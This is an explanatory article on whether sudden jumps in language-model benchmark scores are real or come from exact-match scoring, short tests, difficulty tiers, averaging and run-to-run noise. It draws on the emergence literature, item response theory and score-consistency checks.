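# Whether benchmark scores show discrete steps or are artefacts of measurement

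## What a step in a score can mean

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI systems, together with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) and to track progress between generations. On most benchmarks, scores climb gradually as models grow, but on some they appear to move in steps, and researchers disagree about why. The steps may reflect something discrete in the models, such as a skill that a network either has or lacks. They may also come from the way people build, score and average the tests.

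One of the best-known examples of a step comes from arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The models got almost nothing right across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero on the same test until their score jumped at 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted either jump. But the paper also reports that, on six tasks with jumps of this kind, the probability that models assigned to the correct answers was already improving at sizes where the scores were flat.

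### Four kinds of step

At least four different patterns go by the name of a step.

- Scores spaced by a fixed unit. Every value is a whole multiple of some amount, as every free electric charge is a whole multiple of the electron's. A test of 40 equally weighted questions produces this pattern by construction, since the score can only be a multiple of 2.5 percentage points.
- Scores in separate clusters. Values bunch around two or more levels with few in between. The distances between the levels need not be equal.
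- Jumps with model size or training time, as in the arithmetic example.
- Shifts in the trend across released models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. The top score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Among models without that training the rate was 6 points a year.

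Evidence for one of these meanings does little to support another. Any two clusters have some distance between them, so it takes at least three to test whether that distance repeats, as a fixed unit would require. A jump with model size is weaker evidence about size than it looks, because the curve usually rests on a single trained model at each point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add long numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times. At a certain size the most common score jumped, while the average over all the runs rose much more gradually, because the share of successful runs was growing gradually. The clusters were real, but the size at which the jump appeared was partly luck. Trend shifts are measured across different products from different companies, built by different methods, so even a clean break in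 the line would leave open whether any one model's abilities come in discrete pieces.

### From output probabilities to a score

A language model's raw output is a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. It equals minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30 and a probability of 0.13 gives a loss of 2.04.

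A model's probabilities go through several operations before they become a published score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced these operations for multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.10 and the others 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. The remaining 0.70 goes to text that is not one of the options. The evaluator discards that remainder and rescales the four probabilities to sum to one, which gives the correct option 0.33 and the most probable wrong option 0.40. The evaluator then applies a metric, the rule that turns outputs into a score. The usual metric awards 1 point if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so this model gets 0. A slightly better model, with 0.13 on the correct option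 and the same probabilities on the other three, gets 1.

Each operation weakens the relationship between a model's score and its training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the logarithm of the correct answer's probability tracked training computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of items. Rescaling the probability among the answer options reduced that share to about 40%, and all-or-nothing scoring reduced it further. Much of the weakening therefore occurs before any threshold is applied. The rescaled figure depends on how probability shifts among the wrong options as well as on the probability of the right one.

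Evaluators often score written answers by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. A continuous metric instead changes slightly when the model's output probabilities change slightly.

The last operation is averaging. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write a benchmark score as the mean, over all items, of the model's expected success at each item's difficulty. Measured progress therefore depends on which difficulties the test contains. If the test has no items in some range of difficulty, a model can improve a good deal in that range with almost no change in its score. Gains and losses can also cancel. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and from one model size to the next, success falls from 60% to 50% on the easy half and rises from 10% to 20% on the hard half. The benchmark score is 35% both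 times. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that the score on such a mixture can look flat and then suddenly rise, although success on neither half changes abruptly.

The horizontal axis of these plots shows model size or training compute. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²² operations, close to the point where GPT-3's arithmetic score jumped. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters, so runs that differ only in their seeds are repeats of one experiment. Large models are too expensive to train many times.

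### The logistic item curve

A model's success on an item is usually a matter of chance to some degree. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from the study of human testing, supplies the standard curve for that chance. If the model has ability C and the item has difficulty D, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success, P, is 50%. On an item of difficulty 5, models with abilities 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have chances of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The models are evenly spaced in ability, yet the first gain is 10 points and the second is 38. A benchmark whose items all had difficulty 5 would show the same surge. If the items were instead spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10, the scores would rise steadily, at about 13%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 87%.

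The formula above is the Rasch model, the simplest version, in which every item has the same slope. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a common extension that gives each item its own slope, so some items can separate strong from weak models more sharply than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, replaces difficulty with the time a task takes a human, and defines a model's "time horizon" as the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

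The numbers on such a scale are partly a convention. Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does multiplying them all by some factor and dividing the slopes by the same factor. Ho and colleagues had to choose a scale, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. A one-point gap between two models therefore has no significance of its own. Comparing gaps can be meaningful only on an interval scale, where equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Using the logistic formula means assuming this property without establishing it.

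### Tests for a real step

Any claim of a step needs a comparison with what the data would look like without one. For units and clusters, this comparison is called the null model. The null model for a claimed unit is a spread of values in which whole multiples of the unit are no more common than other values. For claimed clusters, it is a distribution with one peak. Zhao and colleagues used a standard procedure, Hartigan's dip test, to measure how far their runs departed from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution. For a jump, the baseline is a smooth change in ability passed through the metric actually in use. For a shift in trend, it is a single line through all the releases.

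A step in a score can also be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a larger pool of possible questions, which gives every score a standard error. For a model that gets half of 100 independent items right, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 5-point lead on such a test may well be noise.

Six questions help to distinguish a step in the models from an artefact, which is a pattern that comes from the test, the scoring rule, the averaging or chance.

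1. Does the step survive a continuous metric? A theorem in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives the reason for asking: a score with a threshold can jump while the quantity beneath it moves only by increments as small as one likes. A jump in the thresholded score is then evidence about the metric and about where the crossing happened. Some steps do survive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and within single training runs.

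2. Does it survive finer resolution? Resolution is the smallest difference in score that a test can register. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, set it at one divided by the number of items, so a 100-item test cannot distinguish a success rate of 1 in 100,000 from zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, got round this by drawing answer after answer, up to about 100,000 for an item, until one passed. Small models that ordinary scoring puts at zero turned out to succeed at rates of around 1 in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with size. Hu and colleagues prefer this to a change of metric. In their view a smoother metric cannot explain a sudden rise in exact match, and exact match is often what people care about.

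3. Does it survive more data? A pattern that arose by chance should fade as items and models accumulate. Sometimes the shortage is of model sizes: in March 2023 outsiders could query only four models of the GPT-3 family, with nothing between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and almost any curve looks abrupt across a gap that wide. The data also have to be of the right sort. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement is confined to a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between items, then in the worst case no number of repeated attempts at the existing items will reveal it. Only new items in the gap can do that.

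4. Does it survive repeated runs? With one run per size, a lucky seed following an unlucky one looks just like a threshold. Zhao and colleagues could pick out seeds that gave a smooth curve and seeds that gave an abrupt one, from the same data and the same training settings. Outsiders cannot put this question to a commercial model, which its developer releases as a finished product, so claims about trends across releases have to rest on the other tests.

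5. Does an independent instrument show it? MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* (2026) reports a smooth rise in AI success across thousands of real-world tasks, where METR's work had suggested rapid surges. Disagreement of this kind is hard to interpret. One instrument may be at fault, or the two may cover different sorts of work, and progress may really be more sudden in one than in the other.

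6. Did anyone predict its position in advance? A person who tries enough candidate units on a fixed set of numbers will eventually find one that fits, so a unit counts for much more if someone named it before the measurements came in. The same standard applies to smooth curves. Hu and colleagues forecast the score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on a code-writing test before training it, using only smaller models, and came within 0.05%. On some other tasks the curve bent upwards faster than their formula allowed, though it remained smooth. For trends, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits each candidate curve to earlier releases and grades it on later ones. That is a weaker check than a forecast made in advance, because the analysts already knew how the later models had scored when they chose which curves to try.

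## The BIG-bench jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

The arithmetic test on which GPT-3's and LaMDA's scores jumped comes from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks released in 2022. The tasks range from unscrambling words to answering questions in Persian, and a single task can have several metrics. The models first tested on BIG-bench are now far out of date, but the dispute over their scores produced the best-known argument that steps are artefacts of scoring, and most of the replies to it.

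### How BIG-bench measured a jump

The BIG-bench paper defines two numbers to distinguish sudden from steady improvement. Each is the range of scores in a family of models divided by a typical change in score from one model size to the next. The range is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to the smaller of the two models.

Breakthroughness = range / √(median of the squared changes)

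Linearity = range / √(mean of the squared changes)

One huge change among several small ones barely affects the median but raises the mean a lot. Suppose five models of increasing size score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 on one task, and 0, 1, 1, 2 and 40 on another. The first task has a breakthroughness and a linearity of 4, while the second has a breakthroughness of 40 and a linearity of about 2.

Breakthroughness is a fragile measure. If the second task's scores had been 0, 0, 0, 0, 40, the median change would be zero and the ratio would have no finite value. Short tests often produce such runs of identical scores. The formula also uses model sizes only to order the models, so a steady climb can look like a jump if there is a wide gap between two sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues, who reprinted the formula in 2023 as the "emergence score", treated a high value as only suggesting a real jump.

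### The tasks that jumped

Wei and colleagues relied on judgement instead. Two of them went through 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and labelled a task "emergent" if scores stayed near random up to some model size and then rose well above random. They acknowledged that "near random" is partly subjective. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 entries in Wei and colleagues' full list of emergent abilities, which draws on BIG-bench and other sources.

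On two benchmarks outside BIG-bench, models began to beat chance at different sizes. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. Models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed to beat chance on it when given one worked example, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

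The model size at which performance on a task jumps can differ between models. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Better training data may explain the difference, but nobody ran the expensive experiments needed to isolate the cause.

The original BIG-bench paper reported that the loss on a task could improve smoothly while accuracy jumped, and suggested that the metric might be partly responsible. Wei and colleagues confirmed the smooth improvement but thought the explanation incomplete, because the jump remained on three tasks with written answers even under metrics that give partial credit. Many of the jumps were also on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

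### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion into a mathematical argument in their 2023 paper. They start from the well-established finding that a model's average loss falls smoothly as its size grows. The probability that the model gives to the right token must therefore rise smoothly too. If an answer is L tokens long and each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model gets an exact match with probability p^L.

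The table applies this to a ten-token answer. The last column shows the expected number of wrong tokens, a metric that gives partial credit.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance of an exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about 11 percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99, a change less than a third as large, adds about 56 points. The number of wrong tokens falls in direct proportion to the increase in p.

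A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.001 has a 90% chance of getting all 100 items wrong on a 100-item test, so its published score will usually be zero. Several small models with different non-zero success rates then appear on a plot as a flat line at the bottom. At a rate of 0.001, an evaluator would need about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

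The calculation explains why scores stay near zero for so long, but it does not by itself explain why they then rise suddenly. To see this, write the loss per token as (c/N)^a, where N is the model size, c is a constant and a controls how fast the loss falls. This is the kind of curve that Schaeffer and colleagues used as an illustration. The chance of an exact match is then

P = e^(−L(c/N)^a)

Increasing the length L has the same effect as increasing c. A longer answer moves the curve towards larger models without changing its shape on the usual logarithmic size axis. The steepness depends only on a. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, raising the score from 10% to 90% requires a model about 28,000 times larger. If the loss falls tenfold with every tenfold increase, it requires a model about 22 times larger. Exact match therefore produces an abrupt jump only on tasks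 where the loss falls quickly with size.

Some evidence suggests that the loss did fall quickly. On three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues found an "elbow" in LaMDA's loss at about the model size where the scores jumped. The elbow departs from a single smooth law, and it appeared in a continuous metric. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a rival proposal of this kind by Caballero and colleagues, in which the law governing improvement changes at certain model sizes.

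The assumption that errors are independent is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote. For example, a mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong at once. If errors always occurred together, a model with p = 0.80 would get 80% of ten-token answers right instead of 11%. Real answers fall between these two cases, so p^L describes the general shape of the effect but doesn't predict scores accurately.

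### Arithmetic, metrics and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact match, the scores jumped on answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the right answer, and the improvement became gradual. When they generated more problems and went back to exact match, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell geometrically with the length of the answer, roughly in line with p^L.

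This is good evidence about those two tasks, since the outputs stayed fixed and only the scoring changed. But it rests on four model sizes, so there could still be a sharp change in the wide gap between the two largest. Edit distance also rewards things other than arithmetic. Without being able to carry, a model can learn that the answer to a sum has about five digits, and can often get the first digit right by rough estimation. Some of the smooth improvement may come from these abilities.

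Outsiders could not query some models, so Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed those models' published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if the jumps were in the models, the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed any sign of a jump by the breakthroughness formula, and four did by Wei's hand labels. Two metrics, exact match and the usual all-or-nothing grade for multiple-choice questions, accounted for more than 92% of the labelled cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results used those two metrics.

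The survey partly answers one of Wei and colleagues' objections. They still saw jumps under some partial-credit metrics, one of which was a version of ROUGE, which measures overlap between an answer and a set of reference texts. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, scores on the version of ROUGE they examined fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. A metric can evidently give partial credit and still not change in proportion to the errors.

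A search through a benchmark this large would also find some sudden rises by chance, even if every underlying curve were smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million. Those figures multiply to 88,000, which is still large enough for the same problem to arise.

Their remaining experiments deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they instead plotted the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the curve jumped. Scores also jumped for networks that classified handwritten characters when a point required several correct classifications in a row. These experiments show that the choice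 of metric alone can produce a jump, but not how often this has happened in language models.

### Success rates below the reach of a test

Hu and colleagues' repeated sampling, which detects success rates too low for ordinary scoring, also directly tests the formula for P. Taking logarithms twice makes the formula linear, so if it is right, a plot of log(−log P) against the logarithm of model size should be a straight line.

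On three tasks it was nearly straight, including Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emoji. Researchers had often cited that task as a breakthrough. The best forecast for the largest model was almost exact, but the one for Emoji Movie, made by the same method of fitting each item separately, was about 19% too high. The largest model's true success rates were low on all three tasks, at about 6% on the code-writing test and 0.3% on each of the other two. Hu and colleagues showed that the curve is smooth and often predictable where success rates are low, but their models were too small to reach the steep part.

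They also found tasks that the formula does not fit. In eight BIG-bench tasks, a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the plotted line bent, meaning that improvement sped up with model size. On the other three, the smallest models had too few successes to tell whether it bent.

A common explanation for jumps is that hard tasks consist of many steps that must all go right. Hu and colleagues proved that this cannot explain why improvement speeds up. If the steps improve at different rates, models soon master the easy ones and the slowest step limits overall success, so improvement slows down instead. They suggested that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with success depending on whichever works best at a given size. A mechanism that starts badly but improves quickly would then overtake the others at some point. Curves of this form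 fitted the data better, but they have more adjustable parameters, and Hu and colleagues call their check of this idea superficial.

Repeated sampling works only where guessing scores zero. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, which hides any success rate of 1 in 100,000. So the method doesn't help with multiple-choice tests, which accounted for a large share of the reported jumps.

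### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied most directly to the 2023 argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. At regular intervals during training, they recorded each model's average loss on that text and its scores on 12 benchmarks. The three models' scores followed almost the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one with the same loss, so scores depended on loss rather than model size.

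On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, a typical probability of 0.11 for the correct next token. The four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, a set of mathematical word problems and a Chinese translation of those problems. Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics and found the threshold at the same loss.

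One was the probability of the right answer. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps had disappeared under this metric in the 2023 paper. Du and colleagues object that the Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives 0.25 to each letter has half that score, 0.75, even though neither model has any information about the questions.

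Du and colleagues calculated from the published LaMDA curves that only the largest model did better than an even guess on any of the four tasks plotted, so most of the smooth improvement was among models that did no better than an even guess. For this calculation, they inferred that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the Brier score by the number of options. If they are right, the disappearance of LaMDA's jumps is much weaker evidence than it first appeared.

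Du and colleagues found a threshold, but hardly a jump. The score is flat above a loss of 2.2 and climbs gradually below it. Their formula allows for a bend in the curve but not a break. The four benchmarks amount to two kinds of test, each in two languages, so the agreement between their thresholds is less surprising than Du and colleagues suggest. They did not try a continuous metric on the word problems. The number 2.2 is meaningful only within their experiment, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

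### When every option becomes more likely

Multiple-choice tests pose a problem that p^L does not address. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 0.01, and a larger one gives each 0.20. The loss on the right answer falls from 4.6 to 1.6, but only because the larger model is more likely to produce one of the four letters, and its accuracy is still 25%. The probability of the right answer can therefore rise smoothly even if models can't identify the right answer at all up to some size and then improve rapidly.

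This seems to happen in practice. On three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together across the smaller models and separated at about the size where accuracy rose. Du and colleagues point to a similar observation by Xia and colleagues, who had argued that the jumps were artefacts because the probability of the right options rose smoothly. In the same data, the probability of the wrong options had also been rising, and the two diverged only near the end of training.

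The same concern applies to written answers. If a model learns that the next token is a digit but not which digit, the probability it assigns to the right one rises from almost zero to about 0.1. The early improvement in a smooth loss curve may come mostly from gains like this.

In 2024, Schaeffer and several co-authors asked why multiple-choice scores had been so hard to forecast. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the rest evenly over the three wrong options, each has 0.2 and the model scores a point. If it puts 0.45 on one wrong option, it scores nothing. Any forecast of accuracy therefore has to predict the probability of the likeliest wrong option on each item as well as that of the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues examined five model families on 12 benchmarks and found that, for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the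 wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

Averaging over many items does not remove the problem. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only when one of them is a close rival to the right answer, so the shifts don't tend to cancel. The Brier score doesn't help much because it also depends on the wrong options. By 2024, the metric that the earlier paper had used to make jumps disappear looked like a poor basis for prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested modelling every wrong option on every item separately, but were unsure whether anyone could do so accurately enough.

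### Easy and hard items that cancel

Gains and losses on easy and hard questions also seem to cancel out on real benchmarks. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models on them. To keep the wrong options from distorting the score, they used a version of the Brier score that depends only on the right option's share of the probability given to the listed options. As training computation increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly offset each other until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, at which point the overall score began to rise sharply.

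One of the hard questions suggests why larger models might do worse for a while. It asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". The smaller models gave their lowest average probability, 0.18, to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A model can make this mistake only if it can answer the simpler question.

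Part of the pattern may come from the sorting. Wu and Lo defined an item's difficulty by how well the models below the jump had done on it, and then plotted those same models. If small models share a bias unrelated to the subject matter, items where that bias gives the right answer will count as easy. One of their easy questions asks how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The models gave the options 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% average probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, and the correct answer is 90%. A bias toward options near the top of the list would produce those numbers without any knowledge of history. As larger models lost the bias, scores would fall on the "easy" items and recover on the "hard" ones.

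Wu and Lo used the opposing trends to forecast jumps, using results from only the smaller models. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from the standard S-shaped curve on the three datasets they tried. However, they chose the form of their curves after seeing the data, so this was not a blind forecast.

Their results under a continuous metric are harder to dismiss. The jump became a smooth curve on the Persian questions from BIG-bench, as the 2023 argument predicts, but it remained on MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic. Du and colleagues found the same for MMLU using different models and a different horizontal axis.

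### How far the argument reaches

Exact-match scores can jump even when accuracy on every token improves smoothly, as the p^L argument shows. A jump seen only under exact match is therefore not evidence of a sudden change in the model, and anyone who claims such a change needs other evidence. The smooth account is probably right for the two arithmetic tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, though the data cover only a small number of model sizes.

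The argument assumes smooth improvement in the tokens, so it does not establish that abilities in general improve smoothly. In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues call the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in their discussion they say that language models may still have such abilities and that their doubts concern the earlier claims. Later evidence fits the second statement better. The clearest counterexample to the first is MMLU, where two groups found a bend or a jump using metrics that have no threshold.

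Reviews from 2025 did not resolve the disagreement. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) contrasts the claim about metrics with the loss thresholds of Du and colleagues, and adds that some apparent abilities may reflect a general skill at learning from the examples in a prompt. Newer experiments have moved towards training the same small model many times, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues did.

None of the language model experiments discussed here combined closely spaced model sizes, several seeds at each size and a metric that compares the right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Without all three, a bend like the one in MMLU could still come from the mix of items, chance differences between runs, or models first learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

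## Short tests, difficulty tiers and round-number ratings

Exact-match scoring can turn gradual improvement into a jump when an answer has several parts. A test can also produce steps when every answer is a single number or letter. A short test allows only widely spaced scores. Scores level off on a test that has easy and hard items but few in between. Many judges also give the same few ratings repeatedly.

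### The error behind a finely spaced score

A test of n equally weighted items, each marked right or wrong, has a resolution of 100/n percentage points. For example, the hard part of a benchmark called CritPt v2 has 40 research-level physics problems, each worth 2.5 points. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, added it to its main index in October 2026 and reported scores of 72% for GPT-6 Astra, 69% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 45% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

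A model that attempted each of the 40 problems once could not score 69% or 61%, because possible scores would be 2.5 points apart. These scores are possible because, according to its published methodology, Artificial Analysis has each model attempt every problem five times and averages the results over all 200 attempts, which reduces the spacing to half a point.

The finer spacing makes the scores look more precise than they are. For a model that gets half the items right in a single run, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 7.9 points on 40 items and 9.1 points on 30. Repeating the test reduces only part of this error. With K runs,

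(standard error)² = B/n + W/(nK)

W is the variance of a single attempt at an item, averaged over the items, so it measures randomness in the model's answers. B measures how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item. B/n is the variance due to which items the test contains, and extra runs don't reduce it.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) ran one model 128 times on each of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and split the attempts into 16 batches of eight runs. The batch averages had a mean of 27.7% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.0 × √8 = 5.7 points for single runs. The full standard error of a single-run score of 27.7% on 30 problems is 8.2 points, so the choice of problems contributes √(8.2² − 5.7²) = 5.9 points.

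| Runs averaged | Spacing of scores | Error from luck in the answers | Error from the choice of problems | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 128 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Averaging eight runs makes the spacing between possible scores eight times finer but reduces the error by only a quarter. The 2.0-point uncertainty is right for those 30 problems but about three times too small for contest mathematics in general. Comparisons between two models on the same problems are somewhat more precise, because a problem that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so part of the error cancels.

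Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is odd, since a score based on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Either something shifted many answers at once, or some of these figures are ranges. This doesn't affect their main finding that the gains from several recent training methods fell within the spread of scores that an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters produced by chance. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that one model's scores on AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70% in repeated runs, which is 9 to 21 problems out of 30.

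Converting a gain back into test items often helps. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), an audit of automated research, does this for three illustrative gains, which came to five, one and four items.

An evaluator can test whether a gap between scores comes from the length of the test by changing the length. If a 2.5-point gap is only the spacing between possible scores on a 40-item test, it should shrink to 1.25 points on 80 items. A real difference between two models should stay about the same size if the new items are like the old ones. *VAR-MATH* (2025) lengthened contest tests by replacing the numbers in the problems with variables, which worked for 24 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The new version had 126 questions, and scores on it varied less. However, variants of one problem share a method of solution, so 126 variants give less information than 126 unrelated problems.

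### Checking whether a reported score is possible

Psychologists use the argument that ruled out 69% on 40 problems to find mistakes in published papers. Brown and Heathers (2016) named the method in *The GRIM test*, where GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". It applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave whole-number ratings with an average of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 28 times 5.19 is 145.32. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so either the reported average or the reported number of people is wrong.

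Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and found 71 that they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases and could check nine, all of which had reporting errors. Many of the causes were mundane, such as a misstated number of participants or a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. In one article, some apparent errors were false alarms, because the researchers had averaged several questions for each person, which makes the possible averages more closely spaced.

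The check catches fewer errors as samples grow. When an average from 28 people is reported to two decimal places, only 28 of the 100 possible decimal endings can occur, so the check has a 72% chance of catching a randomly mistyped average. With 100 people or more, every ending is possible. For percentages with one decimal place, the check works up to a sample of 1,000, which covers many AI benchmarks.

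Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page, which covers the original version of the physics test, describes the benchmark as having 71 challenges but also mentions running 70 problems. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 35.7%, 35.4% and 32.9% at three different settings. With 71 problems, no number of runs from one to five could produce a score of 35.4%. With 70 problems, four runs could (99 correct attempts out of 280), as could five (124 out of 350), but one, two or three could not. The score therefore supports the figure of 70 and rules out a single run, but it doesn't show whether there were four runs or five.

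The same arithmetic helps test claims that model scores rise in steps of a fixed size. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* has 80 data-analysis tasks, and each model attempts every task five times. One metric credits a task only if all five attempts succeed. Its top three scores are 62.5%, 62.5% and 61.3%, or 50, 50 and 49 tasks out of 80. Another metric averages all 400 attempts, and its top three scores are 71.3%, 71.0% and 70.5%, or 285, 284 and 282 attempts. The smallest possible gap between scores is 1.25 points under the first metric and 0.25 under the second. If the steps were a property of the models, there would be no reason for them to become five times smaller when the evaluator changes the metric.

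### Plateaus between difficulty tiers

A long test scored in the ordinary way can still produce a plateau if its items fall into separate tiers of difficulty. This can happen, for example, when success follows the logistic item curve and half the items have difficulty 0 while the other half have difficulty 6.

| Ability | Easy items right | Hard items right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 0.1% | 13.5% |
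| 1 | 73.1% | 0.7% | 36.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.8% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 63.1% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 73.1% | 86.5% |

An increase in ability from −1 to 1 adds about 23 points to the score. The same increase from 2 to 4 adds only about 10, because the model already passes nearly all the easy items and still fails most of the hard ones. From 5 to 7 it adds about 23 again. A developer whose models gained ability at a constant rate would see scores rise quickly, then slowly, then quickly again.

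The plateau can also make models' scores appear clustered. If models are spread evenly in ability, twice as many will score between 40% and 60% on this test as between 15% and 35%, although both bands are 20 points wide.

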